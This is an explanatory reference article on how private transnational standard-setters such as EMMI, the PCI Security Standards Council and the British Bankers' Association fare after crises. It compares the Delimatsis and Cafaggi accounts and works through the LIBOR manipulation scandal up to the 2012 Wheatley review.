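# Whether private transnational standard-setting bodies survive and adapt after crises

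## What private standard-setters do and what counts as surviving a crisis

Private standard-setters are non-state bodies whose rules firms follow because of a contract, a membership, market pressure or a reference in law. Their rules cover areas such as derivatives trading, food safety, forestry and payment cards. Lawyers and political scientists use the term transnational private regulation when such bodies write, monitor or enforce rules across borders. Like other institutions, these bodies face scandals, accidents and political attacks. Some close, others continue to operate but lose their influence, and a few gain a larger role. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terms, many of which an ordinary mortgage can illustrate.

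Most variable-rate mortgages in Spain follow Euribor, an interest rate that averaged 3.314% in November 2026, up from 2.217% a year earlier. For a household that has just borrowed €150,000 over 30 years at Euribor plus 0.99 percentage points, the monthly payment rises by €93.39 at the yearly review, according to Europa Press' *El Euríbor cierra noviembre en el 3,314%, su valor más alto* (2026). That takes the payment from about €649 to about €743. Many households are in this position, since 38.5% of the home mortgages that Spanish lenders granted in November 2025 carried a variable rate, according to El Periódico's *Las hipotecas vuelven a acelerar y noviembre firma su mejor dato* (2026).

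Euribor comes from the European Money Markets Institute (EMMI), a non-profit association under Belgian law. EMMI's *Governance* page lists its members as the national banking associations of the EU and of the neighbouring EFTA states. A panel of banks reports what it costs them to borrow without collateral. The panel had 21 banks in June 2026, according to EMMI's *Euribor Panel Banks’ Adherence to the Code of Obligations of Panel Banks* (2026). EMMI's *Euribor Benchmark Statement* (2024) describes the method. Each bank uses suitable transactions from the previous day if it has any. Otherwise, it applies formulas supplied by EMMI to neighbouring maturities, other recent trades or its own earlier figures. The calculation drops the highest and lowest 15% of the contributions and averages the rest, and it needs at least twelve banks from at least three countries. Banks could also fall back on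 their own expert judgement until EMMI removed that option during 2024.

RTVE's *El Euríbor sube en noviembre hasta el 3,3% y encarece las hipotecas* (2026) attributed the rise in the household's payment to inflation from the war in Iran and to higher official interest rates. EMMI did not cause the rise, but it controls how Euribor is calculated: which loans count, which banks report, and what happens on a day with few trades. A change in the method that moved the rate by a tenth of a percentage point would cost or save this household nearly €9 a month. A 2016 EU regulation, which EMMI cites, estimated that Euribor underpinned more than €180 trillion of contracts, including over €1 trillion of retail mortgages.

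### How a voluntary rule becomes hard to refuse

In *New Foundations of Transnational Private Regulation*, a legal study, Cafaggi (2010) starts from the premise that joining a private regime is generally voluntary but legally binds those who join. According to the study, joining becomes less voluntary when compliance is a condition for entering a market, a government makes the rules compulsory, or a court recognises them as customary law.

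The simplest route is a contract. The Spanish household accepted EMMI's method when it signed the loan, probably without knowing that EMMI exists. Shops that take payment cards are in a similar position. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program* (2024) requires merchants, service providers, card issuers and acquirers (the banks that process card payments for shops) to comply with the PCI Security Standards Council's data-security standard. Mastercard is a gatekeeper here, a party outside the standard-setter that can exclude non-compliant firms from a market or service.

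A standard has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, even if nobody requires them to. A bank that holds Euribor mortgages and wants protection against a fall in rates needs a counterparty willing to trade on Euribor too, and it finds one easily because many other contracts use the same rate. Users of a rival benchmark would at first have nobody to trade with, even if its method were better.

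Buyers can have the same effect on their suppliers. GlobalGAP is a set of farming standards that Western retailers established. Farmers may decline its certificate, but it has become essential for selling produce in Western markets, according to Partiti, Bijlmakers and Delimatsis (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics of transnational private regulation*. They add that farmers in developing countries find the standards notoriously difficult to implement.

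Finally, the state may rely on the private rule. Spain's official gazette publishes Euribor as a mortgage reference. The EU's Renewable Energy Directive of 2009 set sustainability requirements for biofuels and relied on private schemes to certify production outside the EU.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Transnational Private Regulation*, his epilogue to a book edited by Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), Cafaggi argues that consent means less when there are fewer alternatives. Where private actors supply the only available standard, as they often do in bank payments, persuasion can become coercion in practice.

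### Who writes, who checks and who punishes

Regulation involves writing a standard, monitoring whether firms meet it, and enforcing it against those that do not. One body may do all three tasks, or several may divide them.

In the payment card industry, several organisations share the work of setting and enforcing standards. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Four Strategic Pillars Define the Role of PCI SSC* (2021), the Council maintained 15 security standards at that date and qualified the assessors who check compliance with them. Qualifying assessors is the work of an accreditation body, an organisation that decides who may audit or certify others. The Council says it does not monitor implementation. It does not see the assessors' reports on individual firms and has no information about fines. The card brands and the acquiring banks enforce the standards, and the brands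 determine the penalties.

The gatekeeper in this arrangement can grant exemptions as well as punish. Under Mastercard's *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025), some smaller merchants no longer have to comply with the card-security standard, so Mastercard decides who must follow a standard that the Council writes. Mastercard also has a representative on the Council's executive committee, alongside Visa, American Express and three other card companies, which makes the Council and the gatekeeper less separate in practice than they are in law.

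According to Cafaggi, separate organisations are more independent of one another but take more effort to coordinate, while a single body coordinates easily but has more conflicts of interest. Dividing the work also makes it harder to assign blame. After a theft of card data, the fault may lie with a weak standard, a careless assessor or a lenient card brand. A body can lose one of its jobs because of the theft and keep the others.

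Cafaggi also separates private regulation from self-regulation, in which firms make the rules that they themselves must obey. Private regulation also involves the people the rules should benefit and those they may harm, through membership or a right to take part in drafting, though he concedes that their voice is still limited. EMMI is hard to classify on this basis. Banking associations make up its General Assembly, which appoints the directors, yet five of the eight directors that EMMI lists are independent. Cafaggi accepts that private regulation in finance is primarily industry regulation, but he includes it because its procedures have become more open. A stricter definition would exclude most of finance, where some of the best-documented crises took place.

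Critics of such bodies often speak of capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve those it regulates or share their outlook. The charge is strongest against those who claim to be independent, such as a banking association's independent directors or its public supervisor. It has less force against the association itself, which is made up of banks and so has no independence from them to lose.

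Public bodies make soft law through their own rule-making procedures. It binds nobody, whereas a private code binds those who sign it. Euribor is subject to private rules, soft law and hard law. EMMI's method is a private rule. In designing it, EMMI took account of the benchmark principles of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, which are soft law. The EU's Benchmarks Regulation of 2016 is hard law, and the EU's securities authority, ESMA, has supervised EMMI under it since January 2022. This kind of arrangement is called co-regulation, in which a public authority sets duties and relies on private bodies for part of the rule-writing, auditing or enforcement.

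### What counts as a crisis

Delimatsis and colleagues treat a crisis as a rare, irregular and unlikely event that threatens an organisation's survival and forces quick decisions. It may be a single event, such as an explosion or a leaked document, but they prefer to study crises as processes. On this view, small disturbances build up during an incubation period before the visible event, and the people in charge overlook or misread them because of mistaken assumptions, poor information or optimism.

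The choice affects how people assign blame. If the crisis is only the explosion, the body can present itself as a victim of bad luck, but if it includes the preceding years, people can ask what the body knew and did not address. The process view is vulnerable to hindsight, however, because an investigator can find warnings before almost any disaster, while similar warnings that led to nothing rarely attract an inquiry.

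Cafaggi defines "crisis" more narrowly than his editors do. In the epilogue he separates crises from regulatory failures and uses the word only for sudden, unanticipated shocks that hit at least a whole sector and come from factors beyond the institutions' control. The 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic clearly fit this definition, but a scandal that a body caused itself probably would not. Partiti and colleagues use a broader definition. Their "regulatory crises" arise from the design or operation of a regulatory system and are often caused by private regulators or the businesses behind them. Their "organisational crises" include anything that keeps a body from attaining its goals, such as damage to its reputation or the prospect of new legislation.

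The wider usage is better for studying what bodies do after trouble, because how a body responds to its own failure reveals a lot about it. Here, a crisis means an event or build-up of events that threatens a body's existence, role or acceptance. Crises can differ in which of these they threaten.

When a body's own rules fail, its competence is in question. In the standard example, banks manipulated LIBOR, the London counterpart of Euribor, through the figures they submitted. The body may only need to rewrite its rules, or someone else may have to take them over.

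An outside accident is harder to interpret. After a rig explodes or a factory collapses, the relevant standard may have been too weak, firms may have ignored a sound one, or auditors may have missed the breach. Everyone involved has an interest in one of these explanations. Partiti and colleagues point out that public authorities may even take the blame for private actors' shortcomings, and that private actors can use the crisis to increase their influence.

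A political or legal attack can strike a body whose rules work well. Opponents may sue it or cut off its funds, or a legislature may start regulating its subject. Partiti and colleagues expect this last development in supply-chain checks, where private schemes will have to replace their own definition of "due diligence" in looking for abuses once public law supplies one. In such attacks, a body's allies and legal footing matter more to its survival than the quality of its standard. Real cases cross categories because an accident or a failure gives a body's opponents a chance to attack, so it is sensible to classify a case by whatever started the trouble.

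### Four questions to put to every case

"Survival" is too loose a word for what happens next. Much of the literature speaks of resilience, which Delimatsis and colleagues stretch to include resistance to change and Cafaggi reserves for adaptation. Four plainer questions avoid the dispute:

1. Does the body still exist?
2. Does it keep its function, meaning the writing, monitoring or enforcing that it did before?
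3. Who now decides what the rules contain and to whom they apply?
4. Do the rules change what firms do?

This four-part test is the reference's own, and none of the scholars above proposes it.

Records show whether a body still exists, except in some cases of merger or renaming. Judging whether its function has changed requires comparing what it did before and after the crisis. To find out who decides, one has to look for the person or office that can overrule the others. For Euribor, EMMI's governing bodies give final approval to changes of method, after a recommendation from an oversight committee and, for material changes, a public consultation, but they must act within limits set by EU law. EMMI therefore still decides the content or application of rules that others follow, which can be called retained authority.

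The question about conduct is the hardest to answer, and the figures that bodies publish are not enough to answer it. Partiti and colleagues report that after the 2009 directive, industry-dominated biofuel schemes that just met the EU's requirements spread much further than older, more stringent ones. Counting certificates would have made private certification look successful, even though the average demand on producers may well have fallen. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, created a less demanding certificate to bring in more suppliers, partly under pressure from competing schemes. Hollowing out occurs when a body or its rules remain in name but become less able to change conduct. Sociologists have long suspected that organisations adopt some reforms only for show, and Partiti and colleagues use their term for such reforms, "ceremonial".

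An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Forty port operators run a Harbour Crane Council, whose standard requires them to inspect every hoist cable every 30 days. A cable snaps and kills six dockworkers. The Council appoints a new director, gives trade unions two board seats and publishes a new standard, which is three times as long as the old one but omits the 30-day rule. Each operator now inspects at whatever interval its own written risk assessment supports, and the Council's auditors check that the assessment exists. Five years later, 55 operators hold the certificate, and the average gap between inspections has grown from 32 days to 70.

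The Council still exists, and it still writes and monitors a standard. Its authority is weaker than it first appears, because only the Council can change the text but it has left the decision that matters to the operators. Conduct has also worsened. Although the Council's annual report would show growth, ports inspect their cables less than half as often as they did before anyone died.

Longer gaps between inspections may be harmless if the ports have meanwhile fitted sensors that detect fraying. In that case the number of cable failures is the figure to examine, so the question about conduct needs a measure close to the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. It is also possible for the practice to continue after the body is gone. If the Council had dissolved in disgrace and the port authorities had copied its 30-day rule into their licences, someone would still be inspecting the cables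 every month.

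## Theories of why private bodies gain or lose authority

Two established accounts of how governments use private bodies imply that a body whose rules have just failed is likely to lose the right to write them. In the delegation account, a government gives work to a private body, much as an owner does to a manager, and can supervise the body more closely or take the work back if things go badly. In the orchestration account, the government lacks that control but steers the body with recognition and support, which it could redirect after a disaster.

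Delimatsis (2023), in *The Resilience of Private Authority in Times of Crisis*, argues that in finance and manufacturing the state has mostly not come back in this way. He also claims that crises tend to leave private bodies with more authority than before. In the book's epilogue, Cafaggi expects nearly the opposite while a crisis lasts.

### Gaining authority from a failure

Delimatsis starts his account before the crisis, when a government lets a private body do some of its regulatory work, either by explicit decision or by leaving the field open. As the body drafts rules year after year, it gains technical knowledge and the trust of the firms that follow them.

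When a crisis comes, ministers and supervisors are busy rescuing banks or banning imports, and the public blames them for what went wrong. The private body has no such emergency to manage and can draft rules faster than a public authority, so it issues and spreads new voluntary standards while officials are still occupied. By the time officials turn to rule-making, firms have adopted the private standards, and a competing public rule would disrupt those firms. Delimatsis gives further reasons why governments find this hard to reverse: several overseers have to agree, politicians call for light-touch regulation, and supervisors may have come to share the industry's outlook.

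He calls the outcome "free riding of private ordering", where private ordering means rule-making by private parties. The bodies free ride because they gain the legitimacy of a public role, while the cost of a failure they helped to cause falls largely on taxpayers. He thinks most of this free riding was reactive in the past, because bodies accepted work that governments offered them. He sees early signs that they now claim authority without waiting for an offer, which he calls proactive free riding.

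Delimatsis expects bodies with a varied membership and loosely connected parts to adapt successfully to a crisis, because some part of such a body is likely to have a workable response. He expects the same of bodies that write standards quickly. These traits can conflict, because members with different interests usually take longer to agree on a text. Delimatsis himself cites Mancur Olson's argument that small groups coordinate better than large ones. A body may therefore need a varied membership to survive and a small inner circle to act quickly, in which case the inner circle probably decides what the new standard contains.

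Delimatsis's boldest claim is that private bodies dissolve or lose authority because new challengers, typically private ones, have made them less relevant, not because the state has intervened. A single clear case of a government removing a private body from its role would count against this. Cafaggi describes a possible case in European payments, where the failure of self-regulation led to the EU's first payments directive in 2007. LIBOR is more ambiguous, because British authorities had the bankers' association replaced as administrator, but by another private company. That case fits the idea that private authority in general survives crises much better than the idea that the particular body that failed survives them, and Delimatsis moves between the two ideas.

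Banks paid billions in fines over LIBOR, and their association lost the job of running it. Whether private bodies escape the consequences of failure therefore depends on whether one looks at the association, its members or the organisation that takes over the work. Delimatsis presents the theory as a set of hypotheses and calls for long-run studies to test them.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) tests the claim that private rules reduce the demand for public ones. It reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often press for environmental regulation.

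Each group read about voluntary programmes that firms had set up. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

That condition favours incumbents, because a body that already has almost the whole industry as members can meet it within weeks of a disaster, while a new body has to recruit first. However, the experiments were not about the aftermath of a disaster such as a factory fire, when people may want more than a modest programme.

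Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model of a firm, the activists who boycott it and a regulator. Without an active regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott. With one, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, and the activists boycott to make those rules more likely. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. It therefore makes sense for a firm to pre-empt public rules even without a crisis, and a crisis would make this more urgent.

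### States first, private bodies later

Cafaggi argues that crises usually concentrate regulatory power in public hands while governments manage the emergency. He sees no evidence that governments delegate more standard-setting to private bodies then. Power moves back afterwards, but private authority may end up smaller, larger or differently composed.

Cafaggi concludes that private standard-setting might work even in an emergency, which brings his view closer to that of Delimatsis. The usual argument is that an emergency calls for quick decisions that everyone must obey, whereas voluntary standards need time to win firms over. Cafaggi finds this plausible but too simple. Central decisions work well when the regulated firms are alike, but when firms differ and disagree about who should bear the costs, decentralised rules may come sooner and work better. Compulsion also works when people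 broadly accept the rule. He notes that during the pandemic, non-binding guidance could be more effective than binding law where the science was uncertain.

The shift to the state is also uneven. Cafaggi finds it mainly in rule-making and less in monitoring, and during the pandemic private organisations did more of the monitoring than before. A private body could therefore lose control over the rules while gaining monitoring work. A study that recorded only whether the body's "role" had grown would miss this difference.

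Private bodies may recover because governments need them for problems that cross borders. After 2008, American officials wanted to limit the special rights that derivatives traders have when a trading partner goes bankrupt. They could not be sure other countries would change their laws too, so they relied on the industry's trade association, ISDA, to amend the contracts that traders use worldwide.

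Cafaggi also distinguishes resilience, in which a body adapts, from resistance, in which it opposes change. Either kind of body may still be operating ten years later, and some interests within a body may push for adaptation while others resist it. His example of resistance is the World Anti-Doping Agency after the Russian doping scandal.

Cafaggi also separates organisational resilience, which concerns a single body, from relational resilience, which concerns its dealings with public authorities and other private bodies. He considers these relationships more important to study than the organisation itself. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit that writes accounting rules, illustrates the difference. It continued to write rules after 2008 but acquired a public-sector oversight board, according to *Public and private authority in the transnational response* (2017),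 a study of the regulatory response to the financial crisis. The organisation therefore continued, but there was a change in who could put pressure on it.

He also notes that many states have rules setting out in advance who may decide what in an emergency, while private bodies usually have none and improvise. A private body's response may therefore depend heavily on who happens to be in charge.

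### What would separate the two accounts

The two writers disagree partly because Cafaggi defines a crisis more narrowly. The 2008 financial crisis is the best case for comparing their views, since both count it as a crisis.

Comparing a body's authority before a crisis with its authority several years later cannot fully test the sequence Delimatsis describes. In an invented example of that sequence, a cable snaps in March, and the Harbour Crane Council publishes a stricter inspection rule in May. All forty operators adopt the rule by August, and in October the transport ministry drops its own draft regulation because the Council's rule seems sufficient.

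Suppose instead that the ministry imposes the stricter rule by emergency order in April and decides every change to it for the next four years, while the Council only checks the operators' records. The ministry then repeals the order and tells ports to follow the Council's standard. Cafaggi expects this sequence. In both stories, the Council writes the inspection rule five years after the accident, so a researcher needs the record of the years in between to distinguish them.

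The most useful evidence is therefore a dated sequence of private drafts, public drafts and withdrawn proposals, along with letters or minutes that show who approached whom. A public proposal that officials abandoned, giving the private standard as their reason, would strongly support Delimatsis. The absence of a public rule is weaker evidence, since officials may never have planned one. A period in which officials decided matters that the body used to decide would be strong evidence for Cafaggi.

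Delimatsis allows that governments may respond with stricter rules that they barely enforce, so a new law contradicts his theory only if it takes real decisions away from the private body. Cafaggi's claim about the return of private authority is compatible with almost any long-run outcome, so evidence could contradict only his claim about the first months and years.

The record should also begin well before the crisis. In *Between Public and Private Heterarchy in an Age of Intangibles and Financialization* (2023), Cerny and Belmonte argue that states have long been losing the capacity to regulate as finance, production and communications spread across borders and private interests organised by sector. If they are right, private bodies would gain authority with or without crises. If the Crane Council had taken over a new area of port safety every other year before the accident, its taking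 over another afterwards would be little evidence that the accident had an effect.

### The politics after 2008

*Public and private authority in the transnational response* reports that in 2011 the political scientists Helleiner and Pagliari sorted explanations of international financial regulation into three groups. The first emphasises the leading states, so that the outcome of a crisis depends on what the most powerful governments want. The second looks at politics inside countries, where banks, voters and legislators compete over what their government will support abroad. The third stresses networks of regulators and private experts, who have their own ideas and working habits. The paper adds a fourth group, in which international business captures the regulatory bodies.

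These explanations consider disagreements between and within governments, as well as the contest between states and private bodies. A government may try to take over a private rule and fail because another government refuses to go along. Its finance ministry may also want to take over the rule while its legislature does not. In either case, the private body keeps its role without any skilful action of its own.

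The article itself defends the network explanation. It argues that governments answered the crisis mainly through committees that already existed, many of them at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. It proposes three tests of whether these committees matter in their own right. If they do, they should grow gradually and survive shifts of power among states, their members should argue in terms of shared purposes such as financial stability, and businesses should sometimes fail to stop rules that cost them a lot of money.

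The committees pass the first test fairly easily. Over four decades, every committee the article lists either stayed open or reappeared under a new name or in a larger form. After the crisis, governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board instead of creating a world financial regulator. The new board had a written charter, more member countries and compulsory peer reviews of its members.

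The evidence on shared purposes is weaker. The official documents hardly mention national interests, but officials have good reasons to leave them out. Denmark, joined by France and Germany, campaigned against new rules on banks' reserves of cash and easily sold assets because they threatened the Danish market in mortgage bonds. The campaigners framed the matter as a technical question about which bonds are safe. The article takes this framing as a sign that the committees' purposes constrain even national disputes, but a sceptic could equally see it as a national bargain expressed in technical language.

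The main evidence on costs to business is Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the crisis. It required banks to fund themselves with more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Basel Committee estimated in 2010 that the 94 largest banks would need another €577 billion. Banks fought parts of the package and won delays until as late as 2019. The core requirement was 7%, while the head of Britain's financial regulator thought 15 to 20% would have been right. The article, whose evidence ends in 2011, places the result about midway between what banks wanted and what would prevent another crisis.

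This is indirect evidence about private standard-setters, since public officials dominate the Basel Committee. It does show that a crisis can lead to rules that business dislikes without creating a new regulator. It also suggests that authority may stay roughly where it was because both governments and firms find it easier to work through familiar bodies, a possibility that neither Delimatsis nor Cafaggi emphasises.

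### Why users stay with a poor standard

None of this explains why users stay with a discredited standard. In *The Limits of Private Ordering Within Modern Financial Markets*, Awrey (2014) argues that a standard's success can allow its faults to persist. A good standard contract or benchmark attracts traders by making trade cheaper, and network effects then attract more. Eventually, newcomers may join only because everyone else already uses it.

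Three things keep a better standard from replacing an established one. The first is the network effect. The second is that switching is expensive, because firms have built their contracts and procedures around the old standard. The third is that users have unequal power. Awrey distinguishes the firms at the core of a market, which run the standard or supply much of the trading, from those at the periphery. A large bank can in effect make its preferred standard a condition of trading, and a company that needs the trade has to accept it.

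He thinks the danger is greatest when the core firms also interpret and enforce the rules. He compares them to referees who may bet on the games they officiate, and sees this conflict in the ISDA committees that decide when certain derivatives pay out. Competition or a damaged reputation might restrain such firms in an open market, but in an opaque one their customers may never find out what the firms did.

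There is less direct evidence that users get stuck than the argument might suggest. Awrey relies on a study by Choi and Gulati of government bonds issued between 1994 and 2003. Many of these bonds required every bondholder to agree before a country in trouble could change its payments, so a single holder could block a restructuring. Countries moved only slowly and unevenly to clauses that let a majority decide, even after debt restructurings had exposed weaknesses in the old wording. This fits lock-in, but Awrey acknowledges that the old clause may have been useful because it signalled that a country did not expect to need a restructuring.

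In an invented example of the mechanism, ten firms use an old standard, and each gains 1 for every other firm that uses it, so each gets 9. A new standard is worth 1.5 for every other user, but a firm loses 3 by switching. If all ten switch, each gets 9 times 1.5, less 3, which is 10.5 and better than the original 9. A firm that switches alone has nobody to trade with on the new standard, so it gets minus 3.

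| Other firms that have already moved | Gain from moving | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 0 |

A firm does not gain by moving until five others have moved. Even then, the early movers are worse off than at the start, because a firm on the new standard needs eight others there to get back to its original payoff of 9. If the market splits in half, each mover gets 3 and each firm that stays gets 4. Firms that fear such a split have good reason to wait, even if they all agree that the new standard is better.

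A scandal can halve the value of the old standard without driving away any of its users. Suppose each firm now gets 4.5 from the old standard. A firm that switches alone still gets minus 3, and a firm still needs four others to switch first.

A regulator can break the deadlock by setting a date on which all ten firms must switch. If the firms believe the announcement, the regulator hardly needs to fine anyone, because a firm that stayed behind alone would get nothing. A gatekeeper, such as a large customer, only has to require five firms to switch, because it is then worthwhile for the other five to follow. Paying firms to switch is less effective, because even if the regulator covered the whole cost, a firm would still wait for four others to move.

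Lock-in would also keep a bad public standard in place. If the regulator ordered all ten firms onto a standard worth only 0.8 per user, no firm would gain by returning to the old standard on its own. Lock-in is therefore a reason for someone to coordinate the move, but it does not show that the state will pick the better standard.

Unequal power makes the deadlock worse. Suppose three of the ten firms are dealers, each of which earns an extra 2 from a flaw in the old standard. A joint move would cut each dealer's payoff from 11 to 10.5, so the dealers oppose it, although it would raise the total for all ten firms from 96 to 105. If the other seven left without them, each of the seven would drop from 9 to 6. The dealers would then have reason to follow, but the seven would first have to trust one another to accept the loss.

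Only the body that owns the old standard can rewrite its text and move all ten firms at once. Reform is therefore easiest through that body, which gives governments a reason to work with it after a failure. It can also do nothing, since its users have nowhere to go. Awrey would expect the choice to depend on whether the firms at the core profit from the flaw. His argument explains how a body keeps the field it already has, but not how it wins a new one after a crisis, which would still require something like the quick standard-writing that Delimatsis describes.

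## The LIBOR scandal as a before-and-after test

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was for decades the standard interest rate in loans and derivatives around the world. A trade association, the British Bankers' Association (BBA), ran it with almost no public supervision, and banks on its panel manipulated the rate. The case allows a before-and-after comparison because the BBA faced public doubts about LIBOR twice. In 2008 it made minor changes and kept control. After Barclays reached a settlement in 2012, the British government took LIBOR away from the BBA.

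The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier uses the LIBOR scandal to test Delimatsis's claim that crises tend to leave private bodies with more authority. He concludes that the scandal appears to contradict nearly all of the theory's main predictions. Delimatsis treats the same events as an example of private authority surviving a crisis.

### How the BBA calculated LIBOR

The BBA asked each bank on a panel to estimate the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. in London. It discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. *Assessing Transnational Private Regulation of the OTC Derivatives Market* (Rauterberg and Verstein, 2013) reports that the BBA did this for ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, producing 150 rates. Some of these rates reflected little actual borrowing. For instance, LIBOR included a rate for eleven-month loans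 in Swedish kronor, although no panel bank borrowed substantial amounts on those terms.

The panel banks traded contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, and a committee of their own representatives oversaw how the rate was set. Bankers often argued that this conflict of interest did no harm, because the BBA would discard any answer far from the others.

A hypothetical example shows why they were wrong. Sixteen banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The BBA discards the lowest four and the highest four and averages the remaining eight, from 3.05% to 3.12%, which gives 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submits 2.90% instead, the BBA discards that submission, but 3.04% moves into the middle group in place of 3.12%, so LIBOR falls to 3.075%.

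That is a fall of one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point. Over three months on $10 billion of contracts, it is worth $10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼, or $250,000. The effect grows if more banks join in, starting with those at the top of the middle group:

| Banks that submit 2.90% | LIBOR | Fall in basis points | Value over three months on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.085% | 0 | $0 |
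| 1 | 3.075% | 1 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 3.065% | 2 | $500,000 |
| 4 | 3.045% | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 5 | 3.0225% | 6.25 | $1,562,500 |

Discarding outliers limited the damage. A single bank gained no more by submitting 2.90% than 3.03%, because the BBA discarded either figure. But if five banks submitted false figures, the BBA could discard only four, and the fifth went into the average.

According to *Barclays settles allegations that it manipulated key lending rates* (Gandel, 2012), as much as $350 trillion of loans and derivatives depended on LIBOR, so traders could gain a great deal from very small movements. Banks also had a second reason to misreport, because the BBA published each bank's answer and a high one suggested that other banks did not trust that bank with their money. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2012), found that Barclays tried to move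 the rate to help its trading positions, and that during the financial crisis its senior managers ordered false reports to protect its reputation. Discarding outliers does not correct misreporting to protect reputations if every bank does it, because when all sixteen banks lower their answers by a tenth of a point, LIBOR falls by the same amount and no answer stands out.

### The reform that regulators accepted in 2008

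In April 2008, after the American investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, newspapers reported that large banks might be understating their borrowing costs. Studies found that the banks' answers were suspiciously close together. The BBA announced a review, but its senior officials said any problems were small and temporary and the critics had misunderstood the method. A few weeks later, the BBA announced no immediate changes.

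Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, told a colleague that this seemed "entirely inadequate". Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sent King a list of modest reforms. British officials nevertheless let the BBA run a consultation for several months, during which almost all of Geithner's proposals were dropped. At the end of the year, the BBA promised in effect that its existing committee would watch the banks more closely under the same rules. Regulators in both countries appeared to accept this.

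The BBA had reasons for some of its choices. Rauterberg and Verstein point out that its 2008 consultation considered almost every reform that a government review recommended four years later. One was to delay publishing individual banks' answers, so that a bank in difficulty could answer honestly. Only 15% of respondents wanted more secrecy, while 61% preferred the existing arrangement. There was a case for that arrangement, since researchers later found signs of manipulation by comparing individual banks' answers with market data. But the respondents included the banks that supplied the answers, and the BBA was deciding how strictly to supervise its own members.

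Delimatsis's theory fits this period well. Officials were busy with failing banks, and internal discussions show that British officials were reluctant to regulate LIBOR and preferred a private solution. Some of them apparently also suspected the New York Fed of using the crisis to weaken London's position. The British government left LIBOR to the bankers during the worst of the crisis and took control of it only years later, which does not fit Cafaggi's expectation that governments take over more of the rule-making during an emergency.

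### What the Barclays settlement changed

In June 2012, Barclays admitted misconduct and agreed to pay about $453 million to settle with U.S. and British authorities. Of this, $200 million went to the CFTC, $160 million to the U.S. Department of Justice and nearly $93 million to Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA). In return, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the bank. Verdier's chapter dates the settlement to both June and April 2012, but the department's *Statement of Facts* (2012) confirms June. Barclays and the department made their agreement on 26 June, and the authorities announced the settlement the next day.

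Barclays had apparently hoped that settling first would limit the damage, but its chairman, chief executive and chief operating officer soon resigned, and legislators in London and Washington held hearings.

Other banks settled over the following years. Medlin (2023), in *The Political Economy of LIBOR's Demise*, counts about $9.2 billion in penalties between 2012 and 2018, roughly two-thirds of them imposed by American authorities. His total is slightly broader than LIBOR because it includes EU cartel fines over interest-rate derivatives. Verdier puts American penalties on banks that settled after Barclays at more than $4.5 billion. His larger figure of more than $34 billion covers a wider campaign that included cases of tax evasion and sanctions breaches. It shows how aggressive American prosecutors had become towards banks in general, but it is not a total for LIBOR penalties.

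The settlements also set rules for LIBOR submissions. Barclays had to give its own transactions the most weight when it estimated its borrowing costs, keep the staff who submitted the figures apart from the traders, and have a supervisor review the submissions every day. It could no longer link submitters' pay to derivatives trading. UBS, a Swiss bank, accepted essentially the same terms in December 2012. Rauterberg and Verstein call this "regulation by settlement" and consider the terms far more extensive than those of the government review. Public enforcers had thus begun to dictate how individual banks should prepare their submissions while the BBA still ran LIBOR.

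### Did prosecutors make the difference?

Verdier attributes the change to the officials involved. The central banks and bank supervisors who dealt with the problem in 2008 were also fighting a financial crisis, and they needed good relations with banks, industry associations and foreign regulators. Prosecutors and the CFTC's enforcement staff had no such duties. Politicians would judge them by whether they acted firmly, and they were less likely to share the banking industry's outlook. American law also gave them power over foreign banks, which depended on access to dollar payments.

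The order of events supports him. The CFTC began its investigation, the Justice Department joined it, and then, after Barclays settled, the British government commissioned a review of LIBOR. By then, the BBA's reforms had gone unchallenged for more than three years.

The division between the two kinds of agency is less clear than Verdier suggests. The New York Fed is a central bank, and it asked for more in 2008 than the BBA was willing to do, but it had no power over an association in London. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told senators in July 2012 that the Fed had no ability to change LIBOR, as Medlin reports. The FSA appears on both sides of Verdier's comparison, because it supported the BBA's modest reforms in 2008 and then fined Barclays £59.5 million in 2012, according to its *Final Notice* (2012).

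Better evidence may explain some of the change. Officials had newspaper reports and suspicions based on statistics in 2008, whereas in 2012 they had traders' messages and a confession. This partly supports Verdier, because enforcers obtained that evidence. A bank supervisor with the same messages in 2008 might also have acted, though it would have had to act during a banking panic. The panic had eased by 2012, but Europe was in a debt crisis, so Verdier can fairly say that officials still faced other emergencies.

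His explanation works best for the months after June 2012. Prosecutors made the BBA's control of LIBOR very hard to defend, but regulators and central banks, including some that had accepted so little in 2008, designed what came next.

Verdier cites a study that found no sign of manipulation by major banks after 2010 and attributed this to the deterrent effect of enforcement. The first settlement came in 2012, so the fines cannot have stopped the manipulation in 2010. Fear of the investigation or the end of the panic might have stopped it. The end of the panic removed much of the reason to hide high borrowing costs.

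### A new administrator and then no LIBOR

The government asked Martin Wheatley, a regulator, to review LIBOR, and he reported in September 2012. He recommended legislation with criminal penalties for manipulation, a new administrator chosen by public tender, and the removal of 130 of the 150 rates. Parliament put most of his recommendations into the Financial Services Act 2012.

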